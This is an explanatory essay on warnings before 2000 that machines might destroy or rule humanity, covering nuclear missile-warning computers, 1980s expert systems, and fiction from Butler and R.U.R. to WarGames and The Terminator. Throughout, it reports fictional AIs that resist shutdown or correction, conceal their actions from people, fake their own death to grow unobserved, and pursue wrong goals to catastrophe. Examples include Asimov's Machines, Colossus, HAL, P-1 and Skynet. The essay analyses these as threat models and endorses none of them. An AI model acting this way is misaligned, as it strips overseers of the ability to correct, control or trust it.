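# Machines that destroy humanity: popular and academic warnings before 2000 and the later technical arguments

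## What did people in the 1980s think a computer could do to the world?

The idea that machines might end human life, or take charge of it, appears throughout the fiction, journalism and computer science of the twentieth century. In some accounts, a computer reports an attack that nobody has launched. In others, a government lets a program decide when to fire, robots revolt, or machines take over people's work until people have no place left. Since 2000, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have developed a more technical argument about what a very capable machine would do if its makers gave it the wrong goal. A few scientists had stated parts of that argument decades before, mostly for other scientists.

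In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles aimed at each other that could arrive in about half an hour, and both relied on computers to detect an attack. Governments and companies were also investing heavily in AI. A cinema-goer could easily confuse AI with the warning systems, though in practice the two had little contact. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), by the computer scientist Borning, reported that the five largest on-line computers at the American warning centre in 1984 were Honeywells, from a series that dated from the mid-1960s and was used mainly for batch processing (working through jobs in a queue). Such a machine was dangerous because of its place in the chain of command, which a computer could hold without being very intelligent.

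### How missile warning worked

Satellites with infrared sensors could detect the heat of a missile's engine seconds after launch, but a computer took minutes to process the raw readings into a usable form. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and American radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect it within 15 minutes of launch. The results went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), 1,200 feet under the granite of Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and from there to the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska and to the Pentagon. The Soviet Union reportedly had a similar underground centre about 50 kilometres from Moscow.

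Warning of a nuclear attack would come half an hour ahead at best. A submarine just off the coast could put a warhead over an American air base within 10 minutes, according to Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*. Soviet commanders worried about the Pershing II, an American missile in Western Europe, which would have left them 12 minutes or less. Carter, a physicist who later became US secretary of defence, conceded that the government could do very little to prepare American society in 10 or even 30 minutes. But warning was still needed to get bombers and flying command posts off the ground before warheads burst above them. The president also needed some record of the attack's size to choose a reply, because that information would be hard to gather afterwards.

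Computers were needed because a roomful of clerks could not have turned satellite readings into a count of missiles in the few minutes available. But people still made the decisions. When the screens showed an attack, duty officers conferred by telephone and looked for confirmation from a second, independent kind of sensor. The president joined only the highest level of conference, which nobody had ever called. This kind of human judgement ended the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

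*Launch on warning*, the policy of firing missiles when sensors report an attack and before any warhead has exploded, threatened to leave no time for judgement. The alternative, "riding out the attack", means absorbing the blow and replying only after positive proof that it has happened. Launch on warning appealed to some planners because missiles had become accurate enough to threaten even hardened silos. Borning gave a typical miss of 1,300 metres for the old American Titan II and 280 metres for the newer Minuteman III, and Soviet missiles had improved by a similar factor. A commander who waited might have no missiles left to fire, a predicament Carter described with the phrase "use 'em or lose 'em". Launching at once would get the missiles out before the enemy's warheads hit their silos.

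People disagreed about whether the United States had adopted a policy of launch on warning. A Strategic Air Command general told Congress that the country had to keep the option because the enemy could never be certain it would go unused. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, testified that official doctrine was a poor guide to practice and that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning". The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, traces the risk to the war plans, which marked enemy command centres, missile sites and air bases as "time urgent" targets. On that reading, the plans were designed for haste, and better computers alone would not have removed it.

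A computer in this chain follows instructions that somebody wrote beforehand. A program's *specification* is the written statement of what it should do in every circumstance. Borning's example of an incomplete specification is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when NORAD's system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty because the radar at Thule, Greenland, had picked up the rising moon. The equipment was working, but nobody had considered the moon when deciding how the system should act.

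### What "artificial intelligence" meant

AI in the 1980s had very ambitious aims but modest products. In *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* (1985), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, found three kinds of AI product on the market: programs that accepted questions in typed English, vision systems that helped factory robots and inspectors, and expert systems. It also described a robot cart at Stanford University that could find its way through a simple environment at 3 to 5 metres an hour, analysing one picture for every metre.

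An *expert system* is a program of hand-written rules that imitates a specialist's judgement in one narrow field. Each rule has an "if" part and a "then" part, as in "if the temperature is below 65 degrees, then turn on the furnace." To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, wrote their habits down as rules, tried the rules on test cases and went back to ask about the mistakes. In 1985 a practical system was limited to fewer than 2,000 rules, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought the method suitable only for tasks that required no common sense. Four of the ten representative systems it listed were in routine use.

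MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. Doctors entered a patient's symptoms and laboratory results, and the program applied if-then rules to recommend antibiotics. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", reported in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. He also described a case in which it fails. If a doctor enters that the patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. MYCIN could not detect the error because it had concepts for bacteria, tests and antibiotics, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness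 or death.

Current systems such as large language models acquire their abilities through automatic training on huge amounts of data, not from rules that engineers write one by one. MYCIN's makers could trace a bad answer to the rule that produced it and rewrite that rule, but a trained network has no such rule to correct.

Learning of this kind had advocates in the 1980s, but they worked outside what most people called AI. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history of the period in Communications of the ACM, quotes a leading 1983 textbook that dismissed the approach in two sentences. Funding went instead to programs that followed rules. The computer maker DEC used one such program, an expert system called XCON, to work out how to assemble each customer's order, and claimed that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year. In 1983 the Pentagon began Strategic Computing, a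 programme to build machine intelligence for military use.

Some insiders expected AI to crash. At a conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described how it might happen and said that some colleagues already called the prospect the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. The crash came by the end of the decade. By then DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, an expense few other companies could afford.

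In 1985, no machine could resent its makers or outthink them, and the Office of Technology Assessment classed even machines with common sense and the ability to learn as "speculative". Fears about such machines were predictions, but equipment that could give a false warning of attack was already in daily use.

### Five causes of catastrophe

Most of the catastrophes that writers imagined had one or more of five causes. The examples in the table are invented.

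| Cause | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Harm because hardware, software or an operator fails | Water in a cable makes a radar report missiles where none are flying, and a commander fires in reply. |
| Delegation | Harm because people give a machine a lethal decision that they should have kept | A government connects its warning computer directly to its missiles and sends the launch crews home. |
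| Rebellion | Harm because a machine acquires motives such as fear or resentment and turns on its makers | A defence computer discovers that its operators mean to switch it off, takes fright and kills them. |
| Displacement | Harm because machines outcompete people and take their place, with or without violence | Firms run by machines outbid everyone else for land and electricity until people can afford neither. |
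| Wrong goal | Harm because a capable machine pursues a goal that is not what people wanted | A machine with orders to bring cases of disease to zero does so by leaving nobody alive to fall ill. |

Rebellion and a wrong goal are easy to confuse because both end with a machine working against people, but the motives differ. The frightened defence computer has a wish its makers never intended, while the disease machine has no ill will toward anyone and carries out its orders exactly as given.

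One event can also fall under two causes. Suppose a chip fails and produces a false report of attack, and engineers have connected the warning computer so that it launches missiles by itself. The false report is a malfunction, and a working chip would have prevented war that day. The launch is also a case of delegation, because an officer who had to approve it might have doubted the report and stopped it.

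The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) instead sorts launches by who gives the order. In an unauthorised launch, somebody deliberately fires without the president's approval; in a mistaken launch, the president gives the order in response to a false warning; in an accidental launch, a system error fires the missile without anyone deciding to. Although the president is formally in charge of a mistaken launch, a president who has only a few minutes to decide and relies on a computer to know what is happening may do little more than approve the response.

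People who disagreed about launch on warning were often disagreeing about how much of the decision it delegated to machines. *Launch On Warning*, an article in the activist scientists' magazine Science for the People, said the system would leave the decision to launch "entirely to machines", but its next sentence acknowledged that the version most often considered would let the president say yes or no. The physicist and defence consultant Richard Garwin, who favoured being able to launch under attack if American submarines ever became vulnerable, wanted the procedure fixed in advance, with the national leadership judging only whether a massive attack was under way. This was nearly the same arrangement, but the campaigners thought it surrendered the decision and Garwin saw it as a way of keeping it. A plaintiff in San Francisco who shared the campaigners' view argued in court that the secretary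 of defence was already running such a system and that it left the president no time to decide.

The 1960 false alarm caused by the moon falls between malfunction and a wrong goal. It counts as a malfunction because the warning software failed at its job. But the program did what its programmers had written, which was not what they wanted, and a wrong goal does harm in the same way. The two cases differ in the machine's capability. The 1960 system could only raise an alarm and wait for people to respond, whereas the machine in a wrong-goal story keeps acting until it achieves what it was built to do.

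### The warnings and their audiences

The warnings from before 2000 survive in films, novels, journalism, campaign literature and academic papers, and the later arguments come from work published by researchers and philosophers. These sources provide different kinds of evidence. A film shows which danger its makers expected an audience to believe, but it is not evidence of how radar worked. People wrote campaign articles to defeat a policy. Academic papers of the time could be so technical that they barely conveyed the catastrophe at stake. For example, *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) treated the American warning system as a set of sensors, communication links and computers, and compared four response policies in light of how reliable the information was.

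Newspapers brought the same worry to people who did not read such papers. *The Risk of World Suicide in an Age of Great Speed*, a 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, complained that there might be no time to verify an alert. It also warned that a third country could start a war between two others by firing a missile from a submarine, since no one could be certain who had launched it. Phillips's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War*, published earlier in a student newspaper, argued that launch on warning could only make such a war more likely. Borning retold his journal article as a book chapter, which made it accessible to readers outside computing.

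This section covers only part of a large body of writing, and some of the record is closed. Blair wrote a study of command and control and launch on warning for the Office of Technology Assessment. The Pentagon classified it so highly that, as of 2019, the National Security Archive had been unable to find it. Borning could not establish whether Soviet warning computers had also raised false alarms. English-language histories of AI, as Communications of the ACM acknowledges, have treated the field as almost entirely British and American. The works compared here are also mostly American and in English, and a reader in Moscow or Tokyo in 1985 might well have ranked the dangers differently.

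## How did stories before 1980 have machines rule or end humanity?

The idea that machines would take humanity's place is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler applied Darwin's new theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines. He argued that machinery had developed from the lever to the ocean liner far faster than animals and plants evolve. People did the selecting by keeping the designs that served them. They also kept giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to do for machines what intellect had done for people. Eventually, he wrote, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

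Butler's machines have no "evil passions", no jealousy, avarice or ambition, and he ranked them above people in self-control. They don't fit the way people who write about AI now often describe the older fiction, as tales of malicious machines. He expected the machines to treat us kindly, much as a farmer treats useful animals, because they would need us to fuel them, repair them and build more of them. That protection would last only as long as they needed us, and he noticed that people had every interest in ending that need and were already using machines to help make machines. So he called for "war to the death" against all of them. He thought that anyone who replied that this was impossible had admitted that our servitude had begun.

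Butler may have been joking. In 1872 he put a longer version of the theory into his novel *Erewhon*, about a country that destroyed most of its machinery for fear of what it might become, and some reviewers thought he was mocking Darwin. He wrote to Darwin to correct this (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*), calling the theory "obviously absurd" and saying he had developed it "for mere fun", to show how easily an ingenious writer could make nonsense plausible. But he had a reason to play the theory down if he feared he had offended Darwin, and he kept returning to it. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a study of self-reproducing machines in early writing, describes an 1865 letter in which he took nearly the opposite view, that machines extend the human body and improve the species. In *Erewhon* machines are closer to parasites. They spread because people prefer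 comfort to freedom, and people grow feeble because they no longer need their strength.

Other writers took up that decline. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in single rooms where a worldwide Machine supplies everything, and their bodies waste away. When the Machine and the apparatus that repairs it both break down, the people have no other way to live. A simple malfunction causes the disaster, but it would have done far less harm to people who could still look after themselves.

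Magazine writers of the 1920s and 1930s added machines that design their own successors, with each generation arriving faster than the last. S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) treats the takeover as the next stage of evolution. In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), people and machines get on well, but invaders from another solar system kill the people. Taylor and Dorin found that machine takeover was the most prominent theme in this literature and that most of the writers thought the rise of intelligent machines inevitable. In Taylor and Dorin's judgement, only one writer gave much thought to whether people might control how the machines reproduce.

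### The revolt in R.U.R.

*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, gave English the word "robot" (Čapek, 1923). In the play, an island factory makes workers by the million from artificial flesh rather than metal. The engineer who designed them left out whatever did not help with work, including feelings. The robots eventually kill everyone on earth except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

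Before the revolt, workmen in America smash the robots that have taken their jobs, and people arm the robots against the workmen. Governments then buy robots as soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders. Births stop, and the factory's chief scientist, Dr Gall, explains that the robots have become so numerous that people are superfluous. The universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want larger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering robots. Robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one by the time they issue a manifesto ordering all robots to kill mankind and return to work immediately.

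The besieged managers argue about what caused the revolt. Gall blames himself. He had secretly made a few hundred robots more irritable at the request of the general manager's wife, who hoped that robots would hate people less if they were more human. One of these robots, Radius, leads the revolt and wants to be "master over people". The business manager, Busman, points out that Gall altered only one robot in a million. He blames the number of robots, and says they were going to be stronger than people some day and the firm had done all it could to hasten that. Čapek does not settle whether the cause was rebellion, as Gall thinks, or displacement, as Busman thinks. Armies had also delegated killing to machines years before, when they bought robot infantry.

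Butler had assumed that machines would spare people for as long as the machines needed them, but the robots in Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* kill people they still need. The robots have never seen the formula for making robots, and the only copies have been burned in a fireplace. They kill the people who might have reconstructed it. A year later eight million robots have worn out, and the rest cannot make new ones. London critics wanted to discuss the robots, but Čapek replied that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots," according to an online guide to the play.

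### Robots that only want to help

In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), a long story from the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, robots called humanoids follow one rule, the Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm," and never revolt. They arrive in an American town from a distant planet and offer their services to every household. Underhill, who sells a clumsier kind of household robot, is out of business within days and soon has a humanoid in his own home.

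The humanoids' rule is to serve, obey and protect people. These duties conflict, and the humanoids put protection first. Since nearly everything people do carries some risk of injury, the humanoids stop nearly all of it. They take over the cooking and driving, and keep tools and sports equipment out of reach. They rebuild Underhill's house with doors that only a humanoid can open. They also count unhappiness as harm, so people learn to hide it. The humanoids operate on the brains of those who resist or stay miserable.

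Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. Other people had used his discoveries to make weapons that devastated his planet, and he wanted machines that would prevent that from happening again. He no longer trusted anyone with that much power, himself included, so he built the central computer so that no human could interfere with it or change its rule. He has spent the years since trying to destroy it, and his last attempt, made with Underhill's help, fails. The humanoids operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, believing that a brain tumour had made him imagine the whole story. Underhill, who has nothing left to do, sits with folded hands and assures his own humanoid that he is very happy too.

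The humanoids do harm almost entirely because their goal is wrong, not because they have broken down or bear anyone ill will. They are sincere when they announce that "Our service is perfect, at last." *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments posted to the web forum LessWrong in 2012, credits the story with two ideas that researchers later developed: human values are too complicated to fit into a short rule, and a machine may follow the words of an order in a way its author would hate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the second idea "perverse instantiation".

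Sledge also made the directive permanent, which did as much damage as its wording. If he could have rewritten it after the first complaints, the humanoids would have been a nuisance for only a few weeks. He wanted to stop bad people from changing the directive, but he also stopped good people from fixing it. Campbell's earlier story *The Machine* (1935) has a gentler ending. A machine looks after a whole people until they can no longer look after themselves, sees the harm it is doing, and leaves the planet. The humanoids could never decide to leave, because that would expose people to danger.

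Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in a 1942 story, leave room for the same problem. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless that would break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. The second half of the First Law is very close to Sledge's "guard men from harm", and Asimov also put protection above obedience. He got many of his plots from the trouble that the Laws cause when a robot follows them faithfully.

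In *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), four great computers called the Machines run the world's economy, but small problems have appeared, such as a canal falling behind schedule and a steelworks making too much steel. The world's chief administrator suspects sabotage by a society that opposes the Machines. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, concludes instead that the Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole rather than to individuals. Humanity would suffer without them, so they must protect themselves, and they cause just enough economic trouble to make their opponents lose their jobs.

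Self-protection of this kind is an *instrumental goal*, one pursued because it helps to achieve another. The Machines protect themselves because they have worked out that they could do no good if they were switched off, not because they fear it. They also keep quiet about what they are doing, because people would be hurt to know that they no longer control their own future. The administrator is appalled, but Calvin thinks the result may be wonderful, because there will be no more wars. Her optimism depends on the Machines knowing what is good for humanity, and she concedes that nobody can check whether they do.

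### Bombers that nobody could call back

Novelists could imagine nuclear war ending humanity without intelligent machines. In Peter George's *Red Alert* (1958), a gravely ill American general, sure that war is coming anyway, sends his bombers against the Soviet Union without authority. The Soviets have buried hydrogen bombs that could poison the whole planet, and their leaders plan to set them off if they face defeat. The one bomber that gets through fails to destroy its target, and the world survives.

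In Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), an equipment fault starts a nuclear attack. The title refers to a real precaution: bombers on alert flew to a fixed point and turned back unless they received an order to attack, so they would return if their radios failed. In the novel, a small component burns out and the equipment sends the attack order by itself. Soviet jamming blocks the recall. When the president reaches the crew by voice, they ignore him because they were taught that an enemy could imitate him. They destroy Moscow, and the president orders an American crew to bomb New York to convince the Soviet leader that the attack was an accident.

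Stanley Kubrick based his comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) on *Red Alert*, but in the film the buried bombs go off automatically if a nuclear weapon hits the Soviet Union or if anyone tries to disconnect them. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, explains that a machine makes the threat more believable because it won't hesitate, whereas an enemy might doubt that a human would ever give the order. The threat works only if the enemy knows about it, but the Soviet premier had not yet announced it and planned to do so the following Monday.

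The machines in *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove* have no wishes of their own. *Fail-Safe* begins with a malfunction that better components would have prevented, but the bombers reach Moscow because the air force had trained their crews to ignore later orders to turn back. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the mistake was building the doomsday machine, and better components would not have helped because it works as its builders intended.

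### Colossus and the question of malice

In *Colossus* (1966), the British novelist D. F. Jones wrote about a machine that was meant to help people and also controlled nuclear weapons. An American president hands control of his missiles to a computer, Colossus, because it will never panic or lose its temper. Its designer, Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain with its own power supply to protect it from saboteurs. Soon after it starts work, Colossus detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and asks for a communications link to it. The two exchange mathematics that eventually becomes too advanced for any human to follow. When the governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it.

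Officials then secretly try to regain control. Colossus watches them without comment and responds by killing people. By the end, the joined machines offer humanity a choice between peace under their rule and death. The film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), keeps the main plot.

Colossus was built to prevent war. Governments start wars, so it took power away from them, though nobody had asked it to govern. *AI Risk & Opportunity* treats the novel as a forecast of an arms race in which one computer improves itself enough to take over the planet. That reading omits the more unsettling merger of the two sides' machines. Each side built its machine to hold off the other, and neither had considered that the machines might find it easier to cooperate. Forbin had also repeated Sledge's mistake of making the computer safe from interference, so he could not interfere when he needed to.

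Harlan Ellison's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967) begins similarly, with American, Soviet and Chinese war computers linking up to become a single mind, AM. AM hates people, so it kills all but five and keeps those alive underground to torture them. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL 9000 kills most of its crew because it becomes convinced that their willingness to shut it down endangers the mission, a reason closer to that of Asimov's Machines.

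So early fiction was not all about malice, as some of the best-known works show. It is harder to say whether *most* of it was. Taylor and Dorin chose works for their treatment of machines that reproduce and evolve, and acknowledge that they searched mainly in English. The LessWrong timeline includes only stories that introduced a new idea, so it leaves out those that repeated a familiar plot such as the robot uprising. Neither is a fair sample of what the magazines printed. It can also be hard to decide whether a particular story is about malice. In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), Western forces build killer robots to win a long war and leave them to manufacture themselves, and the robots hunt people down because they were built to do so.

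### Two novels of the late 1970s

By the late 1970s, novelists could set a runaway program loose in the kind of computers readers might have at work. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student writes a program to break into other people's mainframes and loses control of it. The program copies itself between machines over telephone lines. Nobody can switch it off, because it is spread across many computers and their operators do not know it is there.

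According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, P-1 then does three things that later writers on AI worried about. It finds ways to make itself more intelligent, it begins to protect itself and gather resources, and it fakes its own death so that it can grow stronger unobserved. A program may protect itself because a programmer told it to, or because it has worked out that a deleted program gets nothing done. Only the second explanation makes survival an instrumental goal and gives a reason to expect the same behaviour from programs whose makers never thought of it. The timeline treats P-1 as an example of the second. Ryan was also writing about growing up, as his title suggests, and much of P-1's behaviour is recognisably adolescent.

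James P. Hogan, who took advice from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, opened *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) with an accident on the moon. Engineers ask a computer network to clear a ridge from a building site as quickly as possible. The network controls an electromagnetic launcher that throws lunar rock into space, and it uses the launcher to bombard the ridge, nearly killing the people working there. It chose the fastest method because nobody had told it that the people mattered. The medical program MYCIN had a similar gap in its knowledge, since it had no concept of death, but it could only give advice.

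To test whether a more capable network could ever get beyond human control, Hogan's scientists install one, Spartacus, on an isolated space station, give it an instinct to survive, and then attack it. They assume that people can always shut it down if they are prepared for trouble. Spartacus secures its power supply, builds machines to defend itself, and learns from every assault, until the troops on board are fighting for their lives. The war stops when Spartacus works out that its attackers are living beings who also want to survive and decides to leave them alone, though a machine could recognize this and still keep fighting.

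## Why do the machines attack in the films and novels of the 1980s?

In the two best-known American films of the 1980s about dangerous computers, the military has put a machine in charge of its nuclear missiles. The computer in *WarGames* (1983) nearly fires them because it is trying to win a game. Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator* (1984), starts a nuclear war because it has decided that people are a threat. *The Terminator* explains that decision in a few lines of dialogue, and its 1991 sequel gives a different explanation.

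### A computer that plays to win

*WarGames* opens in a missile silo, where two Air Force officers receive an order to launch and must turn their keys at the same moment. The senior officer takes his hand off his key, and the other points a gun at him and shouts at him to turn it. The order was a test, which 22 per cent of crews in the film failed, according to Free Press Houston's *War Games* (2007).

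John McKittrick, a computer specialist at NORAD, thinks the crews failed because "they knew what it meant to turn the key." He wants to take people "out of the loop" and let a computer, the WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), control the missiles. *Is this a game, or is it real?* (Mandel, 2021) quotes the film's sales pitch for the machine. The WOPR fights World War III as a game all day, every day, estimates the damage, counts the dead and "looks for ways to improve the score." The general in charge dislikes the idea, but McKittrick gets his way.

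In the film *WarGames* (1983), a NORAD computer called the WOPR nearly starts a nuclear war because its goal is to win a game. David Lightman, a Seattle schoolboy, reaches it by accident when his home computer dials telephone numbers in search of a games company. He guesses the private password of its designer, Stephen Falken, chooses Global Thermonuclear War from a list of games and plays the Soviet side. NORAD's officers briefly mistake the game for a real Soviet attack. David stops playing, but the computer rings him back. When he asks whether this is a game or real, it replies, "What's the difference?" and carries on playing.

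The computer fills NORAD's screens with phantom Soviet bombers and submarines, and then a full-scale attack. Falken persuades the general to wait and see whether any warheads land, and none do. The computer then tries to launch the American missiles itself by guessing the launch code. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *War Games* (2023), a post on a computer science blog, described the phantom attack as a trick to make people order a launch. It may have been, though the film never shows that the computer means to fool anyone. The same reader pointed out that the system accepts a launch code only at the highest level of alert. The phantom attack had raised the alert to that level, so it helped the computer whether or not the computer planned it.

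The computer acts without malice. The historian Paul Edwards, whom Mandel quotes, compares it to "a game-playing child" with no understanding of reality and no stake in it. According to Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'*, the trouble was that nobody had told the defence network they were just playing. Telling it would not have helped, because it made no distinction between a real war and a simulated one. Its makers wanted a machine that would work out how to fight a war if one came, but they built one that tries to win any war, real or simulated. The film shows the problem of a machine with the wrong goal more clearly than most earlier fiction.

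The computer's goal would have done little harm if McKittrick had not replaced the missile crews with a computer in the opening scenes. He intended the president to keep the decision to go to war, and the president did. But the crews had been the last people who could refuse to launch. Once they were gone, anyone or anything with the right code could fire the missiles.

Near the end of *WarGames*, the general shouts, "Just unplug the goddamn thing!" McKittrick answers that the computers in the silos would treat a shutdown as a sign that an enemy had destroyed NORAD, and would launch. People had arranged for the missiles to fire if headquarters went silent, so that an enemy could gain nothing by striking there first. Because of that precaution, they can't safely turn off the WOPR, even though it doesn't defend itself as Colossus and the humanoids of *With Folded Hands* do.

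Falken and David get the computer to play noughts and crosses against itself. The games keep ending in draws, and it learns that some games have no winner. It then simulates all its plans for nuclear war, finds no winner in any of them, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play." It stops trying to launch the missiles and offers a game of chess.

Nobody has corrected the computer's goal. It stops because it cannot win, and it still does not know that people would have died. The result depends on how it keeps score. Mandel connects the film to President Jimmy Carter's 1980 directive, which planned for fighting a nuclear war "successfully". A character in the film complains that the war room believes in "acceptable losses". If the programmers had shared that belief and counted the side with more survivors as the winner, the computer could have found a winning move and launched.

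### What people took from WarGames

Lawrence Lasker, who wrote *WarGames* with Walter Parkes, took its message to be "don't get humans out of the loop." He recalled in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that NORAD's real commander, General James Hartinger, had told the writers over a drink that he loved it. Hartinger said the Defense Department was always pressing him to remove people to speed things up. Lasker told this story many years later and had an interest in making his film look good, but it suggests that McKittrick's proposal was not pure invention.

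The break-in got more attention in Washington. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and President Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. The following Wednesday he met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks, and described the plot to them at length. Kaplan (2016) reports in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* that some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey replied a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think."

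After fifteen months of memos and studies, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security, in September 1984. Kaplan's account is the best source for this sequence, since he drew on interviews with participants and on documents in the Reagan Library. He says that Reagan's question prompted the work. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the directive's text, opens by citing the rapid growth of computing and telecommunications instead. An earlier draft in the CIA's files, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), has a catalogue date of 1 September 1983, less than three months after the screening. That date is consistent with Kaplan's account, but also with officials having already planned the policy.

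The film brought Reagan a warning that his own government's experts had been giving for 16 years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into networked computers. When the film's screenwriters asked him whether a boy could dial into NORAD, he told them that officers sometimes left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. Donald Latham, the official who supplied Vessey's answer, knew that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already intercepting Soviet and Chinese communications, so he assumed that others could do the same to the United States.

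Policymakers in Washington responded mostly to the threat of hackers like David, not to the threat of a computer with the wrong goal. The directive put the NSA in charge of protecting computers, and Congress later passed a law to undo that because it did not want a spy agency overseeing civilian machines. Congressional committees watched clips of the film in 1984 while considering the first federal laws against hacking.

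Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, remembered it differently. In The Washington Times (2018), he described a computer that "goes haywire" and said the film stayed on Reagan's mind because Reagan feared an accidental launch by either side. Weinberg thought the film strengthened an opinion Reagan already held. He told MEL Magazine that it was "just not true" that films had shaped Reagan's policies towards the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons.

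*WarGames* also gave writers on real missile alerts an easy way to begin. Campbell (1985), in *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts*, opens with the film's general deciding whether to believe his screens. Campbell's retelling ends when the general trusts his own judgement and does not launch, leaving out the last part of the film, in which the computer tries to launch without him. This omission made the film a story about a false alarm, which suited the subject of the article.

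Campbell understood why a government might want to replace its crews. About 115,000 Americans had duties closely connected with nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and the military removed some 5,000 of them each year as unfit, more than a quarter of those for drug abuse. A computer does not drink or get bored, and it carries out its orders. The sober, well-trained crews in *WarGames* fail for a more sympathetic reason: they cannot bring themselves to kill millions of people. McKittrick's computer removes both this hesitation and the risk of drunkenness.

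### What the first Terminator film says about Skynet

Most of *The Terminator* is a chase. A machine that looks like a man arrives in Los Angeles from the year 2029 to kill a waitress, Sarah Connor, before she can have the son who will lead the human resistance against the machines. A soldier, Kyle Reese, follows the machine back in time to protect her, and he explains the war to her while they are hiding.

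Reese says that the machines will start a nuclear war in a few years and that the survivors will not know who started it. In his account, the military had connected new defence computers to everything and "trusted" them "to run it all". He adds, "They say it got smart." It "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side," and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. Reese grew up in the ruins after the war, so he is repeating what survivors told him.

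In The Terminator, Reese's account begins with people delegating their defence to a computer, Skynet. The film gives too little detail to settle why Skynet then attacked them. A defence computer is supposed to identify threats and destroy them. Perhaps Skynet kept doing that job but stopped distinguishing between the enemy and everyone else, in which case it had a wrong goal. Or perhaps it was afraid of people, which would make the attack a rebellion. Nobody in the first film tries to switch Skynet off, and Reese never says that it became self-aware; the sequel introduced both ideas.

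Early audiences of *The Terminator* seem to have paid little attention to why its machines attack. A film historian at Bangor University records mixed reviews and takings of more than $9.7 million in the first ten days, against a budget of $6.5 million. The literary scholar Paul Brians saw the film in Monterey, California, during a conference on war in fiction, and was angry that the mostly young audience cheered for the machine. In *Terminator vs. Terminator*, Brians (1995) quotes a Village Voice reviewer who had seen the same reaction and wrote that "the audience whoops and applauds" when the Terminator appears.

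Brians took *The Terminator* to be about nuclear weapons. He thought it had borrowed Skynet from the film of *Colossus*, and that both films treated the bomb as a modern Frankenstein's monster that turns on its maker. The fatalism of *The Terminator* bothered him. The war is certain, nobody suggests preventing it, and the only sensible response is to learn to fight in the ruins. On his reading, Skynet's reasons hardly matter, because the film uses the war mainly for doom and excitement.

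### What the sequel added

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) retells the story from the machine's side. The resistance has captured a Terminator of the same model, reprogrammed it and sent it back in time to protect Sarah's son, John. During a car ride, the Terminator recites its detailed files on the war to Sarah.

The company Cyberdyne puts its computers into American bombers, which fly without crews and have a perfect record. Congress pays for Skynet, and the military takes human decisions out of strategic defence. Skynet starts work on 4 August 1997, learns at an accelerating rate, and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. "In a panic," the Terminator says, "they try to pull the plug." Skynet responds by firing its missiles at Russia. When John asks why it would attack Russia, since the Russians are now America's friends, the Terminator explains that Skynet knows the Russian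 counterattack will kill its enemies in the United States.

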